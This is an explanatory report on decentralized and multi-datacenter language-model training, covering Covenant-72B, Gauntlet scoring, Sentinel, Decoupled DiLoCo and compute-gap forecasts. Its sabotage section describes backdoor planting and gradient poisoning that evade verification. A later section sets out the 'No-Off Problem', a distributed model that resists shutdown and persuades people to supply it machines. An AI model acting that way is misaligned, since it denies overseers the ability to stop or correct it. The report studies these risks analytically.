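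On average, 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different network IDs over the run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change hands. But one person can also register several IDs, so there could be fewer than 70 independent owners.

With the standard batch size, 16.9 nodes would process about 200 million tokens per round, so the full 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days without interruptions. Covenant AI estimated the token total from the number of nodes and their expected speed, because contributors send only pseudo-gradients and can use faster code or better hardware.

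By the 6ND rule, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is above the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model and about half the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a run. A regulator would have had the same difficulty as the organizers in getting the exact figure.

Although the network was open, a small team steered the training. When fewer nodes than expected took part, the team stretched the learning rate schedule to reach the target number of tokens. When progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

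### Covenant-72B and its rivals

Lidin and colleagues compared their model with two centrally trained models of similar size, Meta's Llama 2 70B and K2 from the open research project LLM360. They also compared it with two earlier decentralized models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B. The last four rows of the table show percentages of correct answers. WinoGrande is a test of common-sense reasoning.

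| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Compute (6ND), FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
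| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

INTELLECT-1's scores are lower here than in Prime Intellect's own report because the two teams tested it differently.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the centrally trained models, and it used little more than half as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Decentralized training may still have reduced its quality, because better data could easily have made up for the loss. Covenant AI used a newer collection of web text than was available to Meta, and finished training on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material that included mathematics, code and examples of following instructions.

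Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens. In small experiments on identical data, they also found that SparseLoCo did better than ordinary training on some of the same benchmarks. They did not train a 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in one cluster, which would have shown whether the training method explains the difference in results.

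The comparison also gives little indication of how Covenant-72B measures up to the frontier models of 2026. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is now a bit old-fashioned. It could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time until the team fine-tuned it, outside the network, to handle 8,192. The resulting chat version scored 26.3 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 2's chat version and 19.1 percent for K2's. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 63.9 percent, well below K2's 79.0 percent.

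The startup Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network, which accepted only approved contributors. Consilience scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, although its training used almost five times as much compute. On MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, it did no better than guessing.

The cause is unclear. Consilience's training data included a lot of code and non-English text, which these English tests don't measure. Its optimizer, DeMo, compresses gradients heavily but exchanges them after every step, unlike DiLoCo. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first training run and described the project as ongoing in March 2026. A comparison published on Bittensor in August still used the same scores, so it gives no evidence of a better successor.

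### Paying for useful work

A network that pays strangers will attract some who want the money without doing the work. Covenant AI's answer is a scoring system called Gauntlet, described by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. It doesn't try to check every calculation. The validator instead applies a contributor's pseudo-gradient to its own copy of the model and measures whether the predictions improve:

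score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the loss on a random sample of the training data, θ the current weights, Δ the contributor's pseudo-gradient and β a small step size. A contribution gets a positive score if it lowers the loss and a negative score if it raises it.

These scores fluctuate a lot from round to round, and in Gauntlet's first long run the validator had time to compare only five nodes per round. The system therefore uses the scores only to rank nodes, and feeds the rankings into a rating that builds up over time, much like players' ratings in online games.

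A cheater could still copy someone else's pseudo-gradient, or register twice and submit the same work under both registrations. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each node its own portion of the data. Training on a text improves predictions of that text a little more than predictions of other text, so an honest contribution should lower the loss more on the node's own portion than on a random sample. The validator records which loss fell more, averages this over many rounds, and multiplies the node's rating by the result. A copier's average tends toward zero, which pushes its pay toward zero too.

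The validator also has checks that take little compute, so it can run them on many more nodes. It looks for contributions that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and for replicas that have drifted from the others. Each failure cuts the averaged factor by a quarter, so a node that fails five times in a row loses about three quarters of its score.

Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest score from each node's score, squares the result, and divides the reward in proportion to the squares. If three nodes are 1, 2 and 3 points above the lowest, they receive 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 of the reward. This favors a few powerful nodes over many weak ones. An owner of ten GPUs should earn more by combining them into one node than by registering each one separately. That's sensible for DiLoCo-style training, which gets worse as the number of replicas grows, but it pushes out owners of ordinary machines.

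Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. As far as they know, this was the first truly permissionless pretraining run of a language model. They acknowledge that the system may miss some hostile behavior, and that one extremely large contribution could disrupt the model before the validator reacts. The software limits the second risk by scaling all contributions to a similar size.

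Contributors who are paid in tokens leave if the tokens don't cover their costs. TAO Daily, a news site devoted to Bittensor, reports in *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* that token prices and the cost of B200 chips left Covenant-72B's contributors little room to optimize. Their performance didn't keep improving as it had in earlier, smaller runs.

### Sabotage and backdoors

Gauntlet is designed for contributors who each hold the whole model and submit changes to it. In a pipeline, where each node runs only one stage of the model, an error in one stage spreads to all the later ones, and by the time it becomes obvious, the software may blame an honest node. *Sentinel* (2026), by Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, proposes a defense for pipelines, which Pluralis had previously left to future work.

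Sentinel places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each keeps a running average of the values that normally pass through and flags any node whose output differs too much from that average. Sentinel bans a node immediately for a very large deviation, or after five smaller ones. The verifiers don't repeat any of the model's calculations, so they can run on ordinary processors.

The main tests used a 600-million-parameter model on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without verification, workers that sent only zeros as activations raised the loss from 3.82 to 11.76 and ruined the model. With Sentinel, the loss was 3.81, and the verifiers took six or seven steps on average to ban an attacker.

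However, when attackers altered the gradients more subtly in several tests, Sentinel detected none of them, and the loss rose to as much as 3.99. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues regard the damage from undetected attacks as limited, but by the slope of Charles and colleagues' formula, an increase that large is equivalent to losing more than half the training compute. In a test with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, Sentinel detected 69 percent of the attackers, and the loss ended 1.3 percent higher than in a run without attackers.

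The system also requires a good deal of trust. The verifiers and the nodes with the first and last layers must be honest, and fewer than half of the workers in any stage can be malicious. Training has to begin with 1,000 steps by honest workers only, so that the verifiers learn what normal values look like.

A patient attacker might prefer to leave the model working well but plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Loss on ordinary text is a poor way to detect a backdoor because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so a contributor could in principle earn Gauntlet's full reward while planting one.

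*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studied how much checking it takes to prevent this. Honest training gradually washes a backdoor out, so an attacker has to keep renewing it. In the paper's simulation, a model owner chose one of 100 trainers for each step, and half of the trainers were malicious. With no defense besides honest training, the backdoor still worked 99.5 percent of the time. When the owner audited a random 10 percent of steps, with a 90 percent chance of detecting any tampering, and reduced a trainer's chance of being chosen again each time it was caught, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2 percent. The model's accuracy on normal inputs stayed at 80 percent.

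The experiment used a small image classifier, and two of its assumptions would be hard to meet in a run like Covenant-72B. The first is that attackers don't know when training will end, since otherwise they could wait and plant the backdoor in the last few steps. But Covenant AI published its token target in advance. The second is that the auditor can tell whether a step was done correctly. Repeating one contribution to Covenant-72B would take 20 minutes on eight B200s, and the result might differ even if the contributor was honest, because Gauntlet lets people change their training code.

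### How ordinary was the hardware?

Eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so a single Covenant-72B node would have been large enough to need registering under the treaty draft, unlike an INTELLECT-1 node. Cruz puts the price of such a machine at roughly $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. At that rate, the average of 24.4 active nodes would have cost about $2.4 million over 81 days. Contributors needed no approval, but the cost limited the run to companies, investors and people who could rent data center equipment.

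No open network has yet trained a large model while letting almost anyone take part. CrowdGPT, a project from December 2026, uses home PCs, but for a very small model. Cruz acknowledges that Macrocosmos left permissionless participation and consumer hardware for later when it trained Orion-100B.

Supporters hope that paying contributors will change this. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that unpaid volunteers could never supply enough compute for a frontier model. The largest volunteer computing network, Folding@home, peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10^18 operations per second) from more than 2 million devices. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which could perform hundreds of times as many operations per second. Bitcoin pays its participants, and by Long's estimate their machines drew about 17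 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much power as Meta's H100s would.

Bitcoin shows how much hardware a token can attract, but its miners use specialized chips that can't train AI models. An AI network would need chips that the big companies also want, and it would have to pay contributors at least what they could earn by renting those chips out. Covenant AI had trouble with incentives even at a scale far below the frontier.

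### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The partnership behind the record run broke up within weeks of the model's release. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports. Three people jointly approved upgrades to the network. Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three votes and made changes whenever he wanted. Dare also accused him of cutting off payments to Covenant AI's subnets, shutting down their infrastructure, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, and selling tokens to pressure the company. The price of TAO fell 15 percent within two hours.

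Steeves rejected these accusations the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that he had no power to stop payments and that his sales amounted to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the payments. But if Dare is even partly right about the votes, one person had a great deal of power over a network that was advertised as having no one in charge.

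Dare said the team would continue its work on decentralized training elsewhere. TAO Daily reports that four days after the team's exit, Steeves had rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and was promising a trillion-parameter model.

Contributors to Teutonic compete to improve a model, whereas contributors to Covenant-72B trained one together. Each contributor takes the current best model, the "king", tries to improve it on their own hardware by any method they like, and submits the result as a challenger. If the challenger predicts a shared set of texts better than the king by a statistically reliable margin, it becomes the new king. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels in the first competition, which ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The method needs hardly any communication, but each contributor must be able to train the whole model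 alone.

The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3 on MMLU, 8 points more than Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. This is impressive if it holds up, but Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify the 12 data sets used in the competition or say whether anyone checked them for the benchmark questions. Details needed to reproduce the scores are also missing. Since contributors trained in private, nobody can say how much compute the model took.

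The next model is to have 110 billion parameters. Teutonic has published a starting checkpoint for it with random, untrained weights.

### Could anyone switch off a collectively run model?

The worry about open networks goes beyond the models they have trained so far. Long, who works at Pluralis and supports decentralized training, has described the danger more clearly than most opponents of the approach. In Long's proposed system, contributors would own shares in a model and earn money when people use it. The model would stay divided among their machines, and extracting a complete copy would cost at least as much as training a new one.

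It might not be possible to switch off such a model. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold all its layers. The machines' owners would lose income by leaving, and if some left, the profits would attract others. A model that could influence people might also persuade them to add machines. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

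Long mentions that outsiders who think a model is dangerous could try to stop its training by joining the network and deliberately contributing bad gradients until the run fails. This works only if the network is bad at detecting sabotage, so Sentinel, which Long co-authored, would make it less effective, as would any other good defense. With near-perfect verification, Long writes, the only option left might be physical, such as disrupting the communication links.

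Long still believes that decentralization would reduce the overall risk, for three reasons. If contributors could together assemble more compute than any company, developers would gain more from cooperating than from racing, and smaller countries could own part of a frontier model instead of depending on foreign ones. Everyone could also inspect the data and the training method, which would give them a better chance of noticing deliberate tampering. And because no one could take the weights away, anyone wanting to remove the model's safeguards would need the other owners' agreement.

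The argument about competition depends on a network outgrowing the largest companies, and none has come close. The argument about openness fits Covenant-72B fairly well, since its data and methods are public, but not Teutonic, where contributors can train on anything. Openness depends on what a network requires of its members, however many it has. Dare and Steeves fought over shared governance.

The protection against misuse doesn't apply to Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI released the weights under a license that lets anyone modify them. Anyone can therefore retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Once a finished model's weights are released, nobody can recall it or shut it down, however it was trained. This is also true of Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centers.

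Covenant-72B would have been easy to interrupt during training. The validator with the most tokens at stake chose which contributions counted and supplied the checkpoints that new nodes needed. When it ran out of memory, nodes fell out of step. All exchanges went through Cloudflare, which could have closed the accounts. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could spread the validator's role among several participants, so the dependence on one validator may not last.

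Stopping one run also doesn't stop the network. After Covenant AI left, TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reported one subnet owner's view that the episode proved Bittensor was decentralized, because the model and the published research survived the team's departure. That is a generous reading, since Bittensor's co-founder restarted the subnet. But he did so in only four days, and the hardware's owners were free to rejoin.

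## What do large developers achieve by linking distant sites?

The biggest AI companies own far more chips than any open network has attracted, but they often can't get enough electricity to run them all in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from 2025, cites projections of 10-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade. Each would need more power than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but 5 would "take some work".

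Several smaller sites are easier to power than one large one. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid were taking over 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build expensive infrastructure for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. If a customer using a few hundred megawatts did, they could find other buyers for the power. Many places also have spare power because the grid is built to meet rare peaks in demand. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 76 gigawatts of spare capacity across the United States, provided data centers cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

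By late 2026, companies were selling products to link distant data centers. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026), and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites across regions. Smaller customers can rent something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to the user as one cluster.

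Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, each with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A Microsoft manager quoted in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described "a network of sites supporting that one job". However, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the network as a way to allocate different kinds of work, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The sites may therefore spend much of their time on separate tasks, which need far less communication between sites than a single pretraining run.

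Large developers also have unused chips at various sites, and chips of different generations, because new ones don't reach every site at once. Ordinary training can't easily combine them.

Hardware failures are another reason to divide a run into independent parts. If each chip runs for a year on average between interruptions, a cluster of 150,000 chips has an interruption about every 3.5 minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. When all the chips work in lockstep, each interruption can stop the whole run.

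### What Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Google was already training across several data centers in 2023. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, Google's own network was fast enough to train the largest model, Gemini Ultra, with ordinary data parallelism between large groups of TPUs, Google's AI chips. In the largest job, the cluster spent 97 percent of its time on useful training, a share known as goodput.

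Google trained a later model on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When a chip failed, the software removed only the affected part of the cluster and continued with the rest. The delay was tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacements would have taken 10 minutes or more. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports an overall goodput of 93 percent.

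OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because it had no single cluster with enough compute. "We had to go to multicluster training," said its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, in a company video excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. He expected the next tenfold increase in scale to require better ways to handle failures.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has said how far apart the buildings were, as Kryś and colleagues point out for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5's chips were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on one campus, so these runs are weak evidence about training over long distances. Epoch AI also mentions a better example, a May 2025 test in which Nvidia used a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

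### A 10-gigawatt run over dedicated fiber

Epoch AI designed a much larger training run on paper to find out whether distance would rule it out. The design puts data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers would together hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI did the calculation.

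The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token. The sites train it with ordinary data parallelism, so they exchange gradients after every batch. The timing works out like this:

- Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each update can take 4.8 seconds.
- An exchange can take up to about 250 milliseconds if it is to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent.
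- Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
- The gradients come to 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. Links of 6 petabits per second can carry that in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only about $410 million. The data centers would cost $90 billion to build, and the server racks another $150 billion.

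The batch size is the most doubtful assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from published research on much smaller amounts of data, and DeepSeek-V3 used batches of only 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were 110 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion, each update would have to take less than half a second, and the exchange would add almost 50% to that time unless it overlapped with computation. A low-communication method would then be more attractive.

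Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power. Connecting many sites adds points of failure, complicates the software and requires permits in several states. A single campus could also run any future training method, including one that needs a lot of communication. The developer Crusoe, for example, has designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts. Above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to link several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

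### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind has developed a training method that needs much less bandwidth and also handles failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) builds on Streaming DiLoCo, in which replicas exchange the model one fragment at a time but must all wait for the slowest. In the new method, the replicas, called learners, never wait for each other. A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and merges their work.

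The experiments divided the model into 24 fragments and merged one at every step, so each fragment had its turn every 24 steps:

1. Each learner trains on its own data. After every step, it tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments, one was enough.
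3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits up to one more step so that other learners can join in. The researchers call this the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and merges their changes, giving more weight to those that did more work.
5. It applies the outer step and sends the new fragment to all the learners. They replace their own copy with it and keep training.

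The weight of each learner's contribution is

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The second factor is there because a step based on more text gives a more reliable update. Suppose learner A completes 24 steps of 100,000 tokens each. Learner B is slower and completes 12 such steps, so it gets half of A's weight. Learner C has lost half its chips and completes 24 steps of 50,000 tokens each. It has processed as much text as B but gets only a quarter of A's weight.

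Plain averaging makes the merged update too small when there are many learners, because their pseudo-gradients point in almost perpendicular directions. The average of M perpendicular arrows of equal length is only 1/√M as long as each of them, so with 16 learners the merged update would be about a quarter of the proper size. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately. In a test with 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

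A learner that has been out of the run for a long time copies the current weights and optimizer data from another learner while the rest continue training. In INTELLECT-1, the whole run had to pause whenever a node joined.

### Failures, mixed chips and borrowed chips

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated how much useful work a cluster would do if each chip ran for a year on average between interruptions.

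| Simulated chips | Ordinary training, everything stops | Ordinary training, only failed parts removed | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), which announced the method, compares 88 percent with 27 percent. The 58 percent in the middle column is a fairer baseline, because Google already removed only the failed parts when it trained Gemini 2.5. With 150,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo would do about 11 percent more useful work than that approach. That gain is worthwhile, but the much larger gains depend on clusters of a million chips or more, and the researchers' experiments used thousands.

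The researchers also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPUs at once, with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further variation in speed. Waiting for all eight learners reduced goodput to 84 percent. Merging as soon as one reported raised goodput to 100 percent, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window, a short wait before merging, kept goodput at 100 percent and brought the score back up to 37.0.

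Another experiment added spare chips partway through training. The run began with four learners, then had 16 for half of its total compute. Without any overhead, the half done by four learners would take 50 percent of the normal time, and the half done by 16, at four times the speed, would take another 12.5 percent. The run took 62 percent, so adding and removing the extra learners added almost no time. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80 percent, because it had to stop to copy the model to them and then exchange gradients over greater distances.

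### Quality and speed

The table compares average benchmark scores for ordinary training and for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners, without any simulated failures:

| Parameters | Tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
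| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the methods perform equally well, which seems right for text. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse in the three shorter runs but equally well in the longest. Results after fine-tuning were mixed. The 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). The researchers also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and again found similar performance.

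In a test over real distances, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four U.S. regions: the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says companies can get from existing connections between data centers. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links.

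The comparison favors the new method, since no company would plan an ordinary run with so little bandwidth. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". A simulation gives a better idea of the difference in network requirements. With eight data centers, a 5-billion-parameter model and one-second steps, ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second for the data centers to spend 95 percent of their time computing. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 if it also compresses the exchanged values to 4 bits.

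These experiments are small by Google's standards. Training 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of the compute that Covenant AI's contributors used to train Covenant-72B. Douillard presents the method as one of several that Google is exploring, and still calls tight synchronization "highly effective" for today's best models.

### Clusters on different continents

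Low-communication methods could also connect clusters much further apart. Suppose a company wanted to train a 32-billion-parameter model on two clusters 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25-gigabit-per-second link.

Light would take about 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, but bandwidth would be the bigger obstacle. Sending 32 billion gradients of 16 bits each would take about 20 seconds, which is far too long to repeat at every step. With Decoupled DiLoCo, each cluster would send only one of 24 fragments per step, which would take less than a second and could happen while training continued.

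The model might not lose any quality, since training with two replicas slightly outperformed ordinary training for Charles and colleagues' larger models. But low-communication training is easiest with two replicas, so even a successful run of this kind would be weak evidence that training would work across a network of hundreds.

### From a few large sites to many small ones

Large developers can reasonably expect little or no loss of quality from linking a handful of sites. If they lay enough fiber, they can exchange gradients at every step and do the same calculation as a single cluster. With slower links, they can use a low-communication method, which works best with only a few replicas.

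The results don't extend to thousands of small sites. In Google's tests of a 2-billion-parameter model without failures, the average image score fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16, although the researchers expect larger models and longer training to shrink this drop. In Horoi and colleagues' experiments, 128 replicas did far worse than that. Every learner must also hold the whole model, and even Google's slowest links were over 30 times faster than a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second.

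Decoupled DiLoCo's way of handling slow and failing machines would be useful to an open network, because it is built to keep going when several nodes disappear at once, a problem that destabilized INTELLECT-1. But the syncer relies on the learners' own reports of how much work they have done. That is reasonable inside one company, but in an open network a dishonest contributor could claim to have processed more tokens than it had and gain more influence over the model. The network would also need a system like Gauntlet to check the value of each contribution.

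The method would be most useful to someone who already owns or can rent several medium-sized clusters and can connect them at a few gigabits per second. They could train one model on all of the clusters without building a large campus. This would not necessarily hide the clusters from overseers.

Epoch AI sees little point in spreading a run over 1,000 or more sites, since very small data centers have few advantages "except perhaps for concealing them". It thinks companies could train large models on spare chips connected over the internet, but are unlikely to produce a frontier model this way.

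## How far are scattered runs from the frontier, and could they catch up?

xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, is the largest training run with a known size. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the compute that Covenant AI's contributors used for the largest run over the internet.

### The gap in compute

| Run | Who supplied the hardware | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used this many times more |
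|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 30 contributors | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Open network | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | One charitable foundation | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Marin is an open research project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model was due to finish training on 1 December 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive donated the compute, which was five times as much as Covenant AI's whole network had assembled.

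The real gap is probably wider than the table shows, because Grok 4 is no longer new and developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. This is only a guess, because newer flagship models don't always use more training compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

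In December 2025, Epoch AI also compared hardware and found a much smaller gap, a factor of about 300. It estimated an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 operations per second for Covenant AI's network and 3 × 10^20 for a frontier data center. But at its estimated speed, the network would have trained Covenant-72B in about six days, and training actually took about 81. The network's estimate is close to the theoretical 8-bit speed of its roughly 24 active nodes, whereas the data center's assumes that its chips achieve only 30 percent of their theoretical speed. Based on the work the network actually did, the data center was more than 4,000 times faster.

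### The gap in capability

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 122 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the best model now scores 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. INTELLECT-1 scores about 98, which is about 24 points below GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was already 20 months old when INTELLECT-1 finished training. Even small, cheap models from 2025, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, score about 140, according to Epoch AI's data.

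The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since GPT-4. At that pace, the 76-point gap between INTELLECT-1 and today's best model equals more than five years of progress. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026.

Covenant-72B's benchmark results are about as good as those of Llama 2 70B from July 2023. GPT-4 was already better than Llama 2 by then, so Covenant-72B was at least three years behind the frontier when it came out in March 2026. It was about five years behind in compute. Assuming the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, those runs passed Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP around early 2021. Better data and methods, many of them published in the meantime, probably explain why it lagged less in capability.

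### If both trends continued

Jaime Sevilla's analysis for Epoch AI in December 2025 found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The time they would need to catch up is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With growth of 20-fold against fivefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. Sevilla's answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000. The decentralized runs in the analysis were between 800 and 8,000 times smaller than Grok 4.

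If decentralized growth slows to 10-fold a year, the gap only halves each year and the same calculation gives 11 years. The answer also depends on the size of the gap and on the frontier's own growth:

| Decentralized growth per year | Gap 1,000, frontier grows 5× | Gap 10,000, frontier grows 5× | Gap 1,000, frontier grows 3× | Gap 10,000, frontier grows 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.9 years |
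| 10× | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 5.7 years | 7.6 years |
| 5× | never | never | 13.5 years | 18.0 years |

These times are for matching the frontier's compute. Matching its capability would take longer, because by Epoch AI's estimate a run spread across 10,000 nodes needs six times as much compute to get the same result. If the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year, making up that difference adds 1.3 years when decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year and 2.6 years when they grow 10-fold.

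Recent growth has been much slower than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished training. That is a growth rate of about fivefold a year, the same as the frontier's. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, someone would have trained a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by November 2026, 50 times as much as Covenant-72B used. The runs that Pluralis and Macrocosmos reported later in 2026 were smaller than Covenant-72B. Some supporters, however, are confident that the gap is closing. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that people who see the race as one between the United States and China are missing a third competitor.

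Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could change the apparent trend. Still, the 20-fold average is high largely because the runs of 2020 were so tiny. A network can grow from a few chips to a hundred in a year much more easily than from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

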